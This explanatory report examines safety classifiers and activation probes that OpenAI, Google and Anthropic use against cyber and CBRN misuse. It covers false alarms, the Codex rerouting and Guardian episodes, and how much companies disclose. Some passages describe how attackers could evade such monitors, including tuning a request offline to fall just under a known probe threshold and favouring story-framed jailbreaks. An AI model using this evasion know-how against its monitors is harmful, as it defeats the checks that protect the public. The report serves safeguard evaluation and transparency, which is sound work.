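After finding a missed attack, the developer can write many variations of it, train the probe on some and test it on the rest, because a probe that catches only the original wording is of little use. The developer also needs harmless examples that look similar, or the fix may cause new false alarms, as happened with Fable 5 and routine coding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that automated attacks and training data closer to production traffic could improve later classifiers.

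An urgent repair doesn't need another month of shadow deployment. In a product with 100 million requests a day, a probe that flags 0.05% of them would produce about 2,100 flags in an hour, enough to measure the overall flag rate to within about 4%. An hour would leave the probe largely untested on smaller groups of specialists, so the developer would have to watch flags on their requests closely after release.

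### The Codex cyber classifiers

OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Codex show how slowly some faults are discovered. The documentation page *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The page doesn't say whether these classifiers are probes. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic and asked users to report mistakes with a feedback command.

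Many users could not see when their requests were rerouted. When OpenAI wrote the page, only an early test version of its command-line program showed a notice, and the other versions were due to get one within days. A week after the model's launch, a paying user noticed Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering (*Ask HN*, 2026). At least one other user blamed wrongful flags on a bug that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. But the first user later reported that the rerouting had returned, even after an identity check that was supposed to restore access.

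OpenAI's documentation attributes such errors only generally to classifiers that OpenAI was still calibrating, and doesn't give the number of users affected. The early design made each mistake more harmful because the company could restrict a whole account as well as a single request. If a developer sends 600 requests a month and gets one false alarm halfway through, a request-level check would weaken one answer, while an account restriction could weaken the remaining 300. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

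API customers faced a different response. Users in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted a notice that suspicious traffic could lead to a temporary loss of access and a cyber-policy error code. Customers can easily count error codes, so they can notice a rise without studying the quality of the answers.

Complaints continued in the spring. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes an April report from someone who was flagged while reorganising user-interface code. OpenAI replied that the report would help it tune the classifier. In July, Vaughan counted at least ten such complaints since April on the site where OpenAI publishes the Codex code, but his article cites only eight, and one of those appears to date from February. Neither number is much help in estimating the false alarm rate, since most users don't file public reports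 and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the classifier checked.

A later version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, still describes the API safeguards as "being calibrated". It warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work and that OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the activity.

The best-documented repair was to Guardian, another part of Codex. Guardian is a language model that reviews the agent's actions according to written instructions. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update on 9 July changed those instructions, and Guardian began to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI reversed the update on 13 July and attributed the problem to a "prompting regression" in its release note, as quoted by Vaughan.

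A short list of everyday tasks would probably have caught this fault before release, since uploading code is one of the most common things a coding agent does. Vaughan is right, though, that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt will be better in every case. The repair restored the previous policy, the format of the requests sent to Guardian and the behaviour of its tools. A developer who saves only the old probe or prompt may be unable to undo an update, because the rest of the system has changed as well.

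## What do companies report about these deployments, and what do they leave out?

Users found many of the faults in Codex's safeguards because they could see refusals, slower answers and error codes. Google's probes have left far less of a public record. Kramár and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their introduction adds that the deployment was recent and that the probes look for cyberattacks. Neither statement covers the following:

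- **Products.** "User-facing" could mean the Gemini app, AI answers in Search, a coding tool or several of these.
- **Probe and threshold.** The paper has a "selected probe", but the researchers selected it for further experiments, and Google may be using another design.
- **Response to a flag.** The paper's general setup allows "a misuse mitigation" when the score passes the threshold. This could be a refusal, a check by a larger model or something else.
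- **Flag rate and delay.** The statements give no figure for either on live traffic.
- **Success.** The researchers don't define it.

"Successful" could mean that the probes caught attackers, that few users complained or that the servers kept up. A probe can do well on one of these and badly on another. If Google had deployed the plain attention probe from the offline tests, users with long prompts would have had little reason to complain, but most long attacks would have gotten through.

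### Offline results and the live system

The paper's offline error rates are good evidence that some probe designs handle long prompts better than others, but much weaker evidence about what Gemini's users experience.

For example, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate, a programmer who sends 600 requests a month would cause about four false alarms. These would be a nuisance if each led to a refusal, but the programmer might never notice them if each led to a quick check by a larger classifier. The offline figure doesn't show how the live system responds to a flag, or whether Google chose a higher threshold for it.

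The live probes may run on a different model from the one the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* show that Google had published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash by the end of 2025. A probe for either model would have needed new training and tests.

### Google's documents up to Gemini 4 Argon

A model card is a short document describing how a company built and tested a model. For its most capable models, Google also publishes longer safety reports, and Google DeepMind directs readers to them for full test results and mitigation plans. In these reports, Google applies its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols for recognising when a model could pose severe risks and for preparing safeguards.

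Several of these documents are probably too old to cover the deployment, which the researchers called recent. Google last updated the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 26 September 2025, more than three months before the probe paper, and published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, also before the paper.

In a later card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, Google DeepMind says it had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". That could mean a new probe, a lower threshold or more refusal training.

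Google released its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers in October 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model's 217-page safety report lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while the model is in use. The list also includes language models prompted or fine-tuned as classifiers, classifiers that use numerical summaries of text, two kinds of pattern-matching rules, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

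*Gemini 4 Argon*, an article on the Italian news site Punto Informatico, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the conversation so far. The second uses unspecified "internal components" to detect inputs that only seem harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and can interrupt the conversation. The second layer sounds like a probe, though the article doesn't use the word. The article gives more detail than the January paper about which products are involved, naming several where subscribers can use Argon, including the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search.

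Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers seven kinds of safeguard in about a page, which is too little to explain how each one works. The section on safeguards in use starts on page 9, and both the section on monitoring after launch and the section after that start on page 10.

Google gives more space to testing. Eight pages of its report cover the misuse safeguards, with separate parts on coverage and resistance to attack for both cyber and CBRN misuse. They also explain how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks. However, thezvi often could not tell what the report's scores meant. The 14-page model card has a similar problem. It says red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but a reader who doesn't know those thresholds can't judge whether they were demanding.

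A reported figure may also describe a version of the model without safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that trusted defenders get a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, while the public version has safeguards that internal and external red teams tested. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon, Argon's successor, builds on the same safeguards. Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software, but Google ran that test without guardrails. A security team using the guarded model can't tell from the score how often a safeguard would interrupt the same work.

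Google now publishes much more than it did in April 2025, when Fortune reported that an expert had called the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager". A spokesperson said at the time that Google would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Probes need new tests whenever the model changes, so that would not be often enough for them. News of Carbon came just over two weeks after Argon's model card.

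### How Anthropic and OpenAI compare

Anthropic's account of its probe cascade is far more complete. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the probe, the larger classifier and how the system combines their scores. They also report how often the system flagged live traffic and how many attempts it took paid attackers to find a weakness. An outside engineer could build something similar from the paper and check whether the method works on another model.

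The paper's live figures come from a shadow deployment, before refusals reached users. The 0.05% flag rate is an average, so a university deciding whether to buy access for its chemistry department would need the rate for chemistry questions.

Anthropic's later documents are less consistent in what they disclose. The system card for Claude Fable 5 confirms that there is a probe for cyber misuse, but Anthropic does not say whether its biology classifiers include one. The revised card also gives no estimate of how much traffic the formerly hidden safeguard on AI development affects.

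OpenAI's system cards describe a two-tier biology monitor in which a fast topic filter passes content to a reasoning model, which judges whether it is dangerous. This resembles the cascades at Google and Anthropic, but OpenAI's description doesn't establish that the first tier reads activations. The results are therefore evidence about safety classifiers in general and can't support claims about probes.

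In its help pages for Codex, OpenAI says it expects rerouting for cyber misuse to affect very little traffic, but it gives no measured flag rate. Very little traffic could mean one request in 100 or one in 10,000, and a customer planning an automated service would need to know which.

The table compares the two January papers with those help pages. "Not disclosed" means not disclosed in these documents. OpenAI reports its safety tests mainly in system cards, which the table does not cover.

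| | Google's Gemini probes | Anthropic's probe cascade | OpenAI's Codex classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Probes, live design not disclosed | Linear probe on all layers, then a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Automated classifiers, design not disclosed |
| Guarded domain | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Live flag rate | Not disclosed | 0.05% in shadow mode | "Very small", no figure |
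| Live false positive rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Robustness tests | Offline jailbreaks and automated attacks | About 198,000 attempts by paid attackers | Not disclosed |
| Outside testers | Not disclosed | Bug-bounty participants | Not disclosed |
| Added delay | Not disclosed | Not disclosed in milliseconds | Not disclosed |
| Data from after enforcement began | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No totals, only users' own reports |

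None of the three documents fills in the row on false positives, which is the row that matters most to users. Anthropic comes closest. Its system flags 0.05% of requests in total, so it can't wrongly flag more than that.

### Which details would help an attacker?

Companies keep details back mainly because attackers could use them to get past the safeguard and competitors could copy them. Anthropic gave the first reason when it explained the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The second probably explains why Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the size of the guarded model confidential in their 2025 study. thezvi thinks Google also kept the Argon report vague to protect trade secrets.

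Both reasons justify leaving out some details, but they are weak for others. An attacker who knows that a system flags five requests in 10,000 still doesn't know which five, or how to change a request so it isn't flagged.

A threshold is more useful to an attacker, but only if they can also calculate scores. Suppose an attacker had the probe's weights, could read the model's activations and knew that the threshold was 0.7. They could rewrite a request on their own computer until it scored 0.69, and only then send it. The company would see no failed attempts. Ordinary users of Gemini and Claude have neither the weights nor the activations, so the threshold alone wouldn't help them much. Companies still have a good reason to keep it secret, because someone might steal the weights later and customers have no use for the number.

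A published average for all users would not help attackers improve their next attempt. They can learn more from the product, by checking for a visible refusal to see whether a particular wording got through. The automated method from UK AISI needs only that information.

Error rates for each kind of attack are more sensitive than an overall flag rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected did far worse on attacks hidden in stories than on published jailbreaks, so an attacker who read the paper would start with stories. Google still published the figures, which help other developers build better probes. The live system may have different weaknesses, but a company that can publish these error rates can hardly argue that an overall flag rate is too dangerous to release.

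A company could also delay publishing the most sensitive results. If testers find that a probe misses attacks in a certain language, the company can retrain the probe before publishing the old and new miss rates. Outsiders would then learn how serious the weakness was and whether the retraining worked.

It is harder to decide whether companies should publish a list of the products that use a probe. If the Gemini app had a probe and a developer service did not, attackers could learn from the list that they should use the developer service. They could also learn this by trying both, but the list would save them time. This objection to publishing the list no longer applies once every product has a probe.

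Figures on delay are less sensitive because attackers can time the answers themselves, so they would learn little more from a published average. If a server holds an answer back while a larger classifier checks it, an unusually slow answer may reveal that the probe escalated the request.

The names of outside testers are among the safest details to publish, because they reveal nothing about the probe to an attacker. They also let readers ask the testers whether they agree with the company's summary. In an earlier post on Gemini 3, thezvi complained that Google did not name the institutions that had tested the model. If testers want to stay anonymous, the company could at least state how long they worked and what access they had.

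### What counts as a trade secret?

Companies can most easily justify commercial secrecy for training data, model sizes and the detailed rules for what to block, because these take a lot of work to produce and a competitor could use them directly. Publishing the rules would also show attackers which requests fall just outside them.

A company can often keep such details private by publishing a ratio instead. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe one of their classifiers only as an internal model about a third the size of another. Readers can work out how much the cascade saves without learning the size of either model.

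A company can also keep its traffic private by publishing its flag rate without the number of flags. If it announced both 50,000 flags a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, anyone could calculate that it receives 100 million requests a day. A competitor couldn't use the rate alone to build a better classifier. The competitor could advertise a lower rate of its own, which might embarrass the first company but would help customers choose.

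Cost is a better reason for leaving out some measurements, but it applies much more to missed attacks than to false alarms, which reviewers can estimate just by reading a sample of the flagged requests.

Suppose reviewers read 500 flags chosen at random and judge 490 of them harmless. The share of false alarms is then 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the false alarms amount to:

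0.98 × 0.05% = 0.049% of all requests

When attacks are rare, this is almost the same as the false positive rate. At two minutes per flag, the review takes about 17 hours. The reviewers would need access to private conversations, but a company that investigates misuse already needs to give some people that access.

The false positive rate depends on how reviewers label borderline requests, and even experts often disagree about those. A company should therefore publish an outline of its labelling rules with the rate, and state how often two reviewers disagreed. Otherwise it could lower the rate by defining more requests as harmful, without improving the answers users get.

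### What the rules require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. For each of these models, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report describing the safeguards and their limitations.

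Under the code, companies have to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which are the two usual reasons for secrecy.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes those risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

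Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules cover only information that the law requires developers to publish, so a company that never mentions its flag rate doesn't have to explain why.

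New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

None of the three specifically requires a company to report a safeguard's false positive rate on live traffic. The duties to report incidents cover events such as serious injuries or loss of control over a model, not the wrongful refusal of a biologist's question. The AI Act lets the AI Office request further information from a company, so the office could obtain the rate even if the company never publishes it.
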